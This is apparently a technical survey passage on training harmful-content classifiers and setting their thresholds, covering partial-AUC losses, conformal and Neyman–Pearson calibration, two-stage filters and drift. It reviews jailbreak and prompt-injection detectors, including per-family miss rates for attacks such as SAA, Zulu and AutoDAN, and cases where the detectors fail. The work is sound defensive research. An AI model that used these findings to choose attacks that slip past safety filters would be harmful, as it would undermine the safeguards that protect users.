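| Jiang and colleagues, unbiased | Exact apart from the penalty | Nearly stationary point in about 1/ε³ steps |

At a stationary point, tiny changes to the parameters no longer lower the loss, and ε measures how close training has come to such a point. Halving ε takes 8 times as many steps at a rate of 1/ε³ and 64 times as many at 1/ε⁶, although the papers define closeness slightly differently. A stationary point can still be far from the best model. Zhou and colleagues prove that training approaches the lowest possible loss, but their proof covers only linear models.

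Jiang and colleagues also bound the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to 1 ÷ (number of hard harmful items) + 1 ÷ (number of hard benign items). Strict limits on the true- and false-positive rates leave fewer hard items, so they require more training data as well as more test data.

### Results on images, molecules and tables

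None of these papers tested on harmful content. Their data are photographs, medical images, molecules and tables of numbers. The lowest FPR cap in their two-way experiments is 30%, far above what a filter could use.

These methods are usually compared with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Yang, Xu and colleagues made this comparison on three collections of photographs, treating one category or group of categories as the positives. The table gives normalized two-way areas, in percent, with a floor of 70% and a cap of 30%. The last column shows the best test-set result among their four variants, so it slightly overstates the method's performance.

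| Positives | Cross-entropy | Full AUC | Hard pairs only | Weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 birds | 9.1 | 18.1 | 11.9 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-10 automobiles | 72.8 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 cats | 23.5 | 31.5 | 23.7 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-100 insects | 31.4 | 63.2 | 46.4 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 fruit and vegetables | 79.7 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100 large mammals | 3.1 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 47.1 |
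| Tiny-ImageNet dogs | 80.9 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet birds | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet vehicles | 90.4 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 92.6 |

Much of the large gains over cross-entropy on CIFAR comes from training for the full AUC, which accounts for almost 90% of the gain on insects. On Tiny-ImageNet, the weighted method beats cross-entropy by only one or two points. Training on the hard pairs alone does worse than training for the full AUC in seven of the nine rows, although it targets the measure more directly.

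Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with a floor and cap of 50%. They used linear models for the first three datasets below and neural networks for the others.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Full AUC | STACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS (tabular) | 0.041 | 0.122 | 0.158 |
| SUSY (tabular) | 0.300 | 0.512 | 0.520 |
| ijcnn1 (tabular) | 0.230 | 0.487 | 0.682 |
| molmuv (molecules) | 0.715 | 0.722 | 0.904 |
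| moltox21 (molecules) | 0.267 | 0.279 | 0.325 |
| nodulemnist3d (medical images) | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.707 |
| adrenalmnist3d (medical images) | 0.507 | 0.554 | 0.546 |

On SUSY, nearly all the improvement comes from switching to the full AUC, but the two-way loss adds much more on ijcnn1 and molmuv. Zhou and colleagues also tuned the bounds used in training, so the best training bounds may differ from those used for evaluation.

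With a floor of 60% and a cap of 40%, Zhu and colleagues' soft method reached a normalized area of 0.580 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.498 for cross-entropy and 0.569 for the better of two methods for the full AUC. On melanoma images, the area rose from 0.340 to 0.420, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.083.

Jiang and colleagues also report gains. When they trained classifiers to tell fungi from insects, the area rose from 0.808 to 0.846 at their stricter bounds. But on CIFAR-10 birds, all seven competing methods score exactly 0.3565 higher at the looser bounds than at the stricter ones, and other tables contain similar fixed differences. Separate training runs would not normally produce this, so the reported margins are weak evidence unless there is an explanation.

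All four groups also trained first with a more ordinary loss, either cross-entropy or one based on the full AUC, and then switched to their own. Yang, Xu and colleagues explain that focusing on hard items from the start carries a high risk of overfitting.

### Training without benign labels

A moderation team may have a file of known harmful posts and a huge amount of unlabeled traffic, but few posts that anyone has confirmed as benign. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*, show how to train for the one-way partial AUC in this situation. Traffic is a mixture of harmful and benign items, so at any threshold

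FPR = ( share of traffic blocked − π × TPR ) ÷ ( 1 − π ),

where π is prevalence. The filter in the first section blocks 0.5895% of traffic and has a TPR of 90% at a prevalence of 0.1%. The formula gives an FPR of 0.5%, the correct value, without any benign labels. Kumagai and colleagues rewrite the partial area in the same way. An earlier heuristic treats the highest-scoring unlabeled items as benign, which would be a bad assumption here, because the top 0.1% of traffic would be mostly harmful if the filter were good.

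The identity is exact, but the training method approximates it. A smooth sigmoid function replaces the count, and the program estimates the score cut-offs from each batch and treats them as fixed when it calculates the gradient. The identity also requires a known prevalence and known harmful items that are typical of all harmful traffic. If those items are only posts that an older filter caught, they will lack the kinds of harm it missed. An error in prevalence matters most at low FPRs. At a TPR of 90%, underestimating prevalence by 0.1 percentage points raises the estimated FPR by about 0.09 points, nearly all of a 0.1% cap. Kumagai and colleagues tested the method on ten image and tabular datasets, which again contained no harmful content.

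### Is it worth doing?

In principle, a good enough model doesn't need a special loss. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classifier that scored every item by its true probability of being harmful would have the highest possible TPR at every FPR, and so the largest possible two-way area for any bounds. This rules out the suggestion by Yang, Xu and colleagues that the true probability may not be the best score for this measure. Cross-entropy already trains a model to estimate this probability, so the two-way loss can help only when limited data, a small model or imperfect training leaves the estimate poor.

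Mislabeled items are the main danger. If 0.5% of the training items labeled benign are really threats, they appear in 0.5% of the pairs when a model trains for the full AUC. An FPR cap of 1% keeps only the highest-scoring 1% of the items labeled benign, so mislabeled threats can make up half of those items, as they can in a test set, and appear in half of the pairs. The squared loss makes this worse because its gradient is largest for the pairs that look most misranked. When paired with a harmful item that scores 0.40, a mislabeled threat that scores 0.95 gets a gradient about 40% larger than a benign item that scores 0.50. Training then lowers the scores of real threats, probably including similar ones with correct labels.

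Some losses limit this damage. The sigmoid loss levels off for badly misordered pairs, and Yang and Ying list the barrier hinge as another for noisy labels. Yang, Xu and colleagues' weights also reduce the damage, because easier items still count. But correcting the labels of high-scoring benign items addresses the cause and improves the model with any loss.

A larger model may raise the measure as much as a new loss does. Yang, Xu and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, to recognize the CIFAR-10 birds, and Jiang and colleagues used the much larger ResNet-18 for the same task. At the looser bounds, the larger network scored 64.2% with cross-entropy, while the smaller one scored 62.4% with the best two-way method. At the stricter bounds, the larger network scored slightly lower, at 28.6% against 31.8%. Other training choices can matter even more. On Tiny-ImageNet dogs, both groups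 used ResNet-18 with cross-entropy, yet one scored 91.5% at the looser bounds and the other 72.2%. The best two-way methods raised these scores by only about 1 and 7 points, respectively. These are rough comparisons between separate studies, one of which has the odd pattern described above.

A two-way loss is probably most useful for a filter that has to stay small, such as a linear probe on a language model's activations. Zhou and colleagues' linear models gained a lot, and retraining a probe takes little compute. A developer could train the same probe with cross-entropy, the full AUC and a two-way loss, using the same cleaned labels and several random seeds, and compare the results at the bounds that will apply in deployment. If the two-way loss doesn't clearly beat the full AUC, the simpler loss is the better choice.

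## Setting the threshold for deployment

The two-way partial AUC can help an operator choose a classifier, but users only ever meet one threshold. The operator can set it in five steps:

1. Freeze the scorer, including the model, its prompt and any averaging over several runs.
2. Collect and score fresh benign items that resemble the traffic the filter will meet.
3. Put the threshold at the score that leaves the target share of these benign items above it.
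4. Measure TPR at that threshold on a separate set of harmful items.
5. If TPR is below the floor, reject the classifier.

The benign items need to be fresh because a classifier that won a comparison probably had some luck with the benign items used in that comparison. If those items got unusually low scores, a threshold based on them would be too low, and the FPR on new traffic would exceed the target.

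The last step is the hardest to follow because an operator can always reach the TPR floor by lowering the threshold, but doing so breaks the cap on the false positive rate. The measured TPR also has sampling error, so with 500 harmful items and a floor of 80%, the filter has to block about 83% of them before the operator can be 95% sure that the true rate is above the floor.

Some developers use rules that ignore the cap. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each of its guard classifiers. The first maximizes the Youden index, which is TPR minus FPR. At this threshold, under the normal model from the section on bounds, a filter with an AUC of 0.99 would have a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. On the service with 10 million requests a day, it would wrongly block about 500,000. The second threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful item, which guarantees no misses on the test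 set but does not limit the FPR.

### On average or with high probability

A threshold that meets the FPR cap on the calibration set (the held-out items used to choose the threshold) can still exceed the cap on new data. If the set has 2,000 benign items and the cap is 1%, the simplest rule is to choose a threshold that leaves 20 of them above it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a test of this rule on 1,000 simulated datasets with a cap of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true FPR below the cap, and cross-validation did no better.

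**Conformal calibration** keeps the FPR within the cap on average. With n benign items and a cap c, the threshold is the r-th highest benign score, where

r = c × (n + 1), rounded down.

For 2,000 benign calibration items and a cap of 1%, r is 20, so the filter blocks anything that scores above the 20th-highest score among them. If a new benign item comes from the same source as the calibration items, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. It is blocked if it ranks in the top 20, which has a probability of 20 ÷ 2,001, just under 1%.

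That average is over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) stresses this limitation. If scores have no ties, the FPR from one calibration set follows a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution. In the example, the realised FPR has a 47% chance of exceeding 1% and a 95% chance of falling between about 0.6% and 1.5%.

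An experiment with a watermark detector, which checks whether a particular model wrote a text, shows the same spread. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) used 200 unwatermarked texts to choose a threshold for a 5% FPR, then measured the FPR on the other 800. Over 20 random splits, the measured FPR ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, close to the 1.7 expected from sampling error alone.

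**Neyman–Pearson classification** instead keeps the FPR within the cap with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method of Tong and colleagues also uses the r-th highest benign score, but r is now the largest number for which

Pr( Binomial(n, c) ≤ r − 1 ) ≤ δ.

The operator accepts a risk of at most δ that the FPR exceeds the cap c. The threshold is too low only if fewer than r calibration items fall in the top share c of all benign traffic, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With 2,000 items, a cap of 1% and δ = 5%, r is 13. The average FPR is then about 0.65%, which leaves a margin below the cap.

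The margin lowers the TPR. For the filter with an AUC of 0.99, TPR is 83% at an FPR of 1% and 79% at an FPR of 0.65%. If the minimum acceptable TPR is 80%, this filter would pass under conformal calibration and fail under the Neyman–Pearson rule. An operator who recalibrates every week on new items can reasonably accept the average guarantee, because the overshoots and undershoots in FPR tend to cancel. An operator who has promised a regulator or a customer that the FPR is below 1% needs the stricter Neyman–Pearson rule.

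Both methods assume that the operator uses one threshold. For operators who expect to change the threshold later, Bates and colleagues also offer an upper limit on FPR that holds at every threshold at once. With 1,000 benign items and 90% confidence, an apparent FPR of 2.5% has an upper limit of about 3.8%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a simpler bound, which adds √( log(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n ) to the target. At 95% confidence, getting that term below 0.1% takes more than 1.8 million benign items, so the bound is of little use for strict FPR caps.

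None of these guarantees limits the miss rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for a prompt that keeps a guard's miss rate below a limit with high probability while letting as many benign queries pass as possible. This suits guards that return only a verdict, because the operator can adjust the prompt instead of a threshold. Whichever error rate a method limits, the operator still has to measure the other on separate items.

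### How many benign items are enough?

Conformal calibration needs r to be at least 1, so n must be at least 1 ÷ c − 1. With a cap of 0.1% and only 998 benign items, r rounds down to zero, the threshold is infinite and the filter blocks nothing. The Neyman–Pearson rule needs

n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − c).

| FPR cap | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
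| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

At these minimums, the threshold is the highest benign score in the calibration set, so a single unusual item can determine it. With 999 items and a cap of 0.1%, the true FPR has a 37% chance of exceeding the cap and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. As with test items, near-duplicates don't count separately toward these minimums.

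With more benign items, the operator can choose a threshold whose FPR is closer to the cap. The next table uses the Neyman–Pearson rule to keep the FPR at or below 0.1% with 95% probability, for a filter with an AUC of 0.999 under the normal model. If the operator knew the exact threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, this filter would have a TPR of 90%.

| Benign items | Threshold | Average FPR | TPR at that FPR |
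|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | highest benign score | 0.03% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.05% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.08% | 89% |

Harmful items in the benign set make the threshold too strict. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyzes this effect for conformal methods. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 items labeled benign are harmful and all 10 score above the threshold. The 20th-highest score is then the 10th-highest among the truly benign items, and the FPR is about 0.5% instead of 1%. For the filter with an AUC of 0.99, TPR falls from 83% to 76%, so an operator with a floor of 80% would reject a filter that meets it at the intended 1% FPR.

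*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the Neyman–Pearson rule for label errors by choosing a less strict threshold. Checking the labels of the highest-scoring items is simpler, but the threshold will be too lenient if reviewers discard benign items merely because they look suspicious. The new traffic must also resemble the calibration set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on curated prompts can miss their target on real users' requests.

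### A test on email

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal calibration with ordinary threshold selection for three language models. The task was to detect unwanted email, and 71% of the positives were spam rather than phishing. The results are therefore useful for seeing how calibration works with different kinds of scores, but don't show what TPR a filter for dangerous requests would have.

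The target FPR was 1%. Ordinary selection used a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and conformal calibration used 2,000 other legitimate emails. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for the task, but only prompted the other two models.

| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: FPR / TPR | Conformal threshold: FPR / TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
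| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, conformal calibration cut the FPR from 0.040 to 0.008 but lowered recall (TPR) by 6.3 points. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of turning scores into better probabilities, didn't change the FPR or TPR of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o, because neither method can separate emails with tied scores.

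The guarantee probably contributed little to the improvement. If the true FPR were 4%, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would score above the threshold, and chance would almost never reduce that to the 17 allowed by a 1% limit. More likely, the ordinary method set the threshold at a score that many legitimate emails shared and then blocked all of them. If so, counting the blocked validation emails would have revealed the problem. Bista and colleagues point out that conformal calibration doesn't improve the ranking, and that someone who knew the test labels could choose the same threshold.

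GPT-4o shows why the last of the five steps matters. Its conformal threshold easily met the cap, but its TPR of 56.4% was far below any plausible floor, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject it. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave 105 distinct scores and a TPR of 73.2%, at an FPR of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised TPR to 80.0%, at an FPR of 1.1%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email could pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

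Conformal calibration had less room to improve BERT because BERT's scores were fine-grained. In a simulation where 2% of emails were unwanted, it reduced the number of emails BERT wrongly flagged from 83 to 58 per 10,000, with almost no loss of TPR.

### How Anthropic set its thresholds

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the original version of Anthropic's jailbreak filter. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output as it appears. Either can block the exchange, so the researchers had to choose the two thresholds together. They tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest TPR on a set of jailbreak attempts, subject to three limits:

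| Benign test set | Limit on FPR |
|---|---|
| Multi-turn queries from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations | at most 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model |
| Single-turn queries from WildChat | at most 5% |
| OR-Bench | at most 5 percentage points above the unguarded model |

With separate limits, a low refusal rate on easy conversations can't mask frequent refusals on OR-Bench. The resulting system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. If those were the only changes, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. An earlier prototype, with a design and thresholds chosen mainly for robustness, had refused about 44% of traffic.

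*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the 2026 version, whose classifiers Anthropic calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The final system flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without affecting users.

Classifiers calibrated to the same refusal rate can refuse different shares of traffic in production. Anthropic rebuilt the older two-classifier design and compared it with two newer designs, all with thresholds based on a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. In production, the three designs refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of traffic, respectively. The new architecture therefore explains only part of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, since even the rebuilt older design refused far less than 0.38%. But the older design was less robust, and testers found serious vulnerabilities in it almost four times as often per query as in the final system.

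### Why a refusal rate is not an FPR

A refusal rate counts every refusal, right or wrong, and divides by all traffic:

refusal rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

where π is prevalence. If none of the requests in the shadow deployment were harmful, a refusal rate of 0.05% would also be the FPR. If 0.03% were harmful and the filter caught 90% of them, the FPR would be only 0.023%. Finding the actual FPR requires labels.

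Harmful requests in real traffic can also distort calibration. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses "refusal rate" and "false positive rate" interchangeably for WildChat, which consists of real conversations. If 0.04% of those conversations should be blocked and the filter blocks them all, a refusal rate of 0.1% means an FPR of about 0.06%. An operator who treats the 0.1% as the FPR would set a stricter threshold than intended.

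The 0.38 figure counts only the refusals that the classifiers added, so it leaves out benign requests that the model already refused. It also comes from a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of individual queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.25% of conversations with five queries would include a flagged query.

### Two-stage filters

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has two stages. A probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The filter then refuses an escalated exchange if a weighted combination of the two scores exceeds a threshold, which happens for about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

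The next table shows the simpler two-stage filter from the section on bounds applied to the service with 10 million requests a day. The filter's screening stage escalates suspicious requests, and its blocking stage selects which of those to block.

| | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Escalated by the screening stage | 9,500 (95%) | 499,500 (5%) |
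| Blocked by the blocking stage | 8,550 (90% of those escalated) | 4,995 (1% of those escalated) |
| Overall rate | TPR = 85.5% | FPR = 0.05% |

Multiplying the two stages' rates is always correct if the blocking stage's rates are measured on escalated requests. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, derive the same relation for an assistant that first decides whether to speak and then what to say. The assistant gave the expected hint 29.7% of the time when a perfect gate decided when to speak, and 26.2% of the time with a real one. Because the rates multiply, a filter's overall TPR can never exceed the screening stage's TPR.

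Multiplying the two stages' rates fails when the blocking stage's rates come from a general test set. Escalated benign requests, such as the nurse's question about live vaccines, look more suspicious than typical benign requests, and the blocking stage may block them for the same reasons they were escalated.

Suppose the blocking stage wrongly blocks 1% of all benign requests when tested alone. If its errors are independent of the screening stage's, the overall FPR is 0.05%, or 4,995 wrongful blocks a day. If the screening stage escalates every request in that 1%, the overall FPR is 1%, or 99,900 wrongful blocks a day. A correlation of 0.2 between the two decisions on benign requests gives an FPR of about 0.48%, almost ten times the rate under independence.

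Overlap has a much smaller effect on TPR. If the blocking stage catches 90% of all harmful requests when tested alone, the overall TPR is 85.5% with independent errors and at most 90% with complete overlap. An operator who multiplies rates from separate tests is therefore more likely to badly misjudge how many legitimate users are blocked than how much harm is missed.

*Agentic Security* (2026) makes a similar calculation for tools that search for software vulnerabilities. Adding a second judge raises precision from 0.14 to 0.57 if the errors are independent, but gives no improvement if the judge repeats the mistakes of the model before it. The paper recommends a judge that uses a different model provider, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule, and says that prompting the same model twice adds delay without adding a second detector.

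A classifier's confidence doesn't always reveal which errors it shares with another classifier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studies cascades in which a cheap judge passes its less confident decisions to a more expensive one. On most of its test sets, the errors that both judges made were most common among the cheap judge's most confident verdicts, which a cascade never passes on. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, which supports combining different methods. But that comparison used jailbreak attempts, so it is weak evidence about whether the probe and classifier wrongly flag the same benign requests.

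The safest approach is to run the whole filter on the same labeled items and count what it blocks, because a better component can make the system worse. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) replaced classifiers in a multi-stage filter for prompt injection. Using the Prompt Guard 2 classifier in two stages lowered the filter's overall TPR, and using ProtectAI v2 in those stages doubled its FPR.

The evaluator also has to calculate both costs and detections for the policy the filter actually uses. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) compares filters that block only when both stages flag an item with those that block when either does. It reports that an earlier implementation combined the costs of one policy with the detections of the other. With the rates in the example and independent errors, blocking when either stage flags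 a request would give a TPR of 99.5% but an FPR of almost 6%.

Conformal and Neyman–Pearson calibration both work for a two-stage filter if the operator treats it as one scorer. The operator sets the screening threshold on separate data, then gives every request that isn't escalated the lowest possible score, while escalated requests keep their final score. The operator then chooses the blocking threshold from all the benign calibration items, not just the escalated ones. With 2,995 benign items, only about 150 might reach the blocking stage, but all 2,995 count toward the minimum sample size. Trying many pairs of thresholds on the same items and keeping the best would invalidate the guarantee.

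### Thresholds by harm category

A miss in one category can be much worse than a miss in another, so a single threshold for every kind of harm is rarely the best choice. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's moderation service doesn't reveal the thresholds it uses to flag content, so developers who want different thresholds for harassment and self-harm instructions have to calibrate their own.

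False positives add up across categories. If each of 13 categories has an FPR cap of 0.1% and the categories wrongly flag different items, the overall FPR can reach 1.3%. Keeping the total at 0.1% with equal shares would leave each category less than 0.008%, and conformal calibration would then need at least 12,999 benign items. The operator can instead choose provisional thresholds that reflect how serious each harm is, divide each category's score by its threshold, and use the largest ratio as the item's score. Calibrating a single cut-off for that score needs only 999 benign items for a total cap of 0.1%, though it doesn't guarantee a particular FPR for each category.

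An overall rate can hide failures in category thresholds. Bluesky's automated moderation compares scores from a commercial classifier, Hive, with fixed thresholds. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found harmful posts that scored just below these thresholds, and others with scores near the maximum in categories for which Bluesky had no rule. Lowering the thresholds could catch the first group, but catching the second would require new rules.

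It helps to keep the rules for what counts as a violation separate from the scorer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) grades each response on how far it legitimizes harm and, separately, how far it enables harm. By default, a response is a violation if it gets the top grade on either scale, but for privacy and sexual content only enablement counts. These rules are in a separate specification, so MLCommons can revise them without changing how it grades responses.

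In a filter with several stages, the range of scores it escalates should also depend on the category. The filter in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) escalates items whose scores are within a margin of the threshold. A wider margin reduces misses but increases processing time. The threshold for toxic content was 0.15, so a margin of 0.05 escalated only scores between 0.10 and 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 escalated everything below 0.30. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised average processing time from about 59 to 75 milliseconds.

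### Adding human review

An operator with human reviewers can set two thresholds. The filter automatically blocks items that score above the higher threshold and sends items that score between the two to a reviewer. The table shows the result for a filter with an AUC of 0.999 under the normal model, on the service with 10 million requests a day.

| Scores | FPR range | Harmful items | Benign items | Action |
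|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the higher threshold | 0 to 0.05% | about 8,600 | about 5,000 | Block |
| Between the thresholds | 0.05% to 0.2% | about 720 | about 15,000 | Review |
| Below the lower threshold | above 0.2% | about 680 | about 9,970,000 | Pass |

If the reviewers made no mistakes, TPR would rise from 86% to 93% without adding wrongful blocks. Lowering the automatic threshold instead would reach the same TPR but wrongly block about 20,000 requests a day. But the reviewers would have to read nearly 16,000 items, of which only about one in 22 would be harmful. Reviewers who see so few harmful items may start to miss them, so the operator should measure their error rates.

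Bista and colleagues propose similar tiers for email, based on how a message ranks among legitimate ones. A message goes to an analyst if its score is in the top 10% of legitimate scores and to a specialist if it is in the top 1%. If it is in the top 0.5%, it is blocked automatically, but the block can be reversed. These limits would not suit the service in the example, because up to 10% of its benign traffic, or almost a million requests a day, would need a person's attention or trigger a block.

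Review also takes time. A social network can leave a post up or hide it while someone decides, but a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds. For borderline requests, a chatbot needs an automatic response that does less harm when it is wrong. Anthropic, for example, sends flagged biology questions to a less capable model.

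## How changes in traffic, attacks and models move both error rates

A filter can meet both its error-rate limits at launch and exceed one later, even if nobody changes its threshold. Harm may become more common, legitimate users may bring new tasks, attackers may find new methods, or the operator may replace the model that produces the scores. Some of these changes call for a new threshold and others for a new classifier.

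### Four kinds of change

The table applies each change to the filter that has an AUC of 0.999 under the normal model. The TPR floor is 80% and the FPR cap is 1%. The threshold stays where it gave an FPR of 1% before the change. Prevalence is 0.1% except in the second row, and each shift in scores is half a standard deviation.

| Change | TPR | FPR | Precision | Normalized two-way area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
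| None | 98% | 1.0% | 9% | 0.74 |
| Harm becomes ten times as common | 98% | 1.0% | 50% | 0.74 |
| New benign traffic scores higher | 98% | 3.4% | 3% | 0.43 |
| New kinds of harm score lower | 94% | 1.0% | 9% | 0.43 |
| A new model raises all scores | 99.5% | 3.4% | 3% | 0.74 |
| A new model lowers all scores | 94% | 0.2% | 29% | 0.74 |

A change in prevalence alone affects precision but not TPR or FPR. A rise in prevalence also increases the share of traffic that the filter blocks, here from 1.1% to 2.0%, so a jump in blocks doesn't prove that the filter has become less accurate. A wave of attacks often includes new methods, which change TPR as well.

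In this example, new benign traffic and new kinds of harm lower the area by the same amount, because both bring the benign and harmful scores closer together. The operator therefore can't tell from a fall in the area whether users or attackers changed. With new benign traffic, the operator can raise the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1%, which lowers the TPR to 94%. With new kinds of harm, the FPR is still 1%, and only a better classifier can recover the lost TPR without blocking more legitimate users.

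If a new model shifts every score by the same amount, the two-way area stays the same, even when the FPR more than triples. A new model can also separate harmful from benign items less well, which lowers the area.

### A failed threshold or a failed ranking

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows both failures on the same data. Biswas set thresholds for several prompt-injection detectors at an FPR of 1% on ordinary prompts, then kept those thresholds for other test sets. The table compares two detectors on 150 injections embedded in documents and 778 benign documents. They are ProtectAI v2, a small classifier, and a language model that answers yes or no and is scored by the probability of its answer.

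| | Language-model judge | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on the original prompts | 31% | 55% |
| AUC on documents | 0.909 | 0.424 |
| FPR on documents | 0.1% | 39.7% |
| Miss rate on documents | 80.5% | 69.3% |

The judge still ranks most injections above most benign documents, but its threshold is too high for documents. ProtectAI v2 has an AUC below 0.5, so benign documents tend to score higher than the attacks, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

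The judge's AUC fell from 0.960 on the original prompts to 0.909, so its ranking got worse too, and Biswas seems too generous in calling the result a pure calibration failure. Under the normal model, an AUC of 0.909 gives a TPR of only about 33% at an FPR of 1%. Resetting the threshold would probably recover some of the missed attacks but leave most undetected.

He also reports that missed attacks score very close to zero, which would mean that sending borderline items to a reviewer wouldn't catch them. But this finding follows largely from the choice of threshold. The thresholds for his three small classifiers were between 0.004 and 0.028, so every miss had to score below 0.028.

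Threshold failures also occur in older security software, such as network intrusion detectors. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports detectors whose AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86 on later traffic while their detection rate at a fixed threshold fell to 8%. For attack families missing from the training data, the detection rate was zero. The F1 score was still above 0.998 because almost all the traffic was benign.

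### Thresholds set on curated prompts

The broadest test of this problem for jailbreak detectors is *Beyond AUROC*. It covers four detectors that read a model's internal computation:

- MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious
- GradSafe, which compares gradients
- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations
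- a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts

A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures how unlikely each stretch of text is according to a language model. The researchers tested all five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve published families of jailbreaks.

They set each threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users.

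| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 results are higher. On WildChat's real conversations, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 cases.

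The gap arises partly because MTK and the linear probe also use Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, which gives those prompts unusually low scores. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain it, since MTK had a lower FPR when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat than on Dolly. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, in both directions, than from Dolly to either.

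Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama-2 its average TPR over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier TPR was high largely because the filter was blocking almost a quarter of benign users.

The averages also hide some nearly complete failures. The table gives MTK's TPR after recalibration for four of the families, with the AUC in brackets.

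| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
| Zulu | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| DrAttack | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
| Average of all twelve | 57.0% (0.935) | 74.2% (0.962) | 60.8% (0.943) | 55.4% (0.912) |

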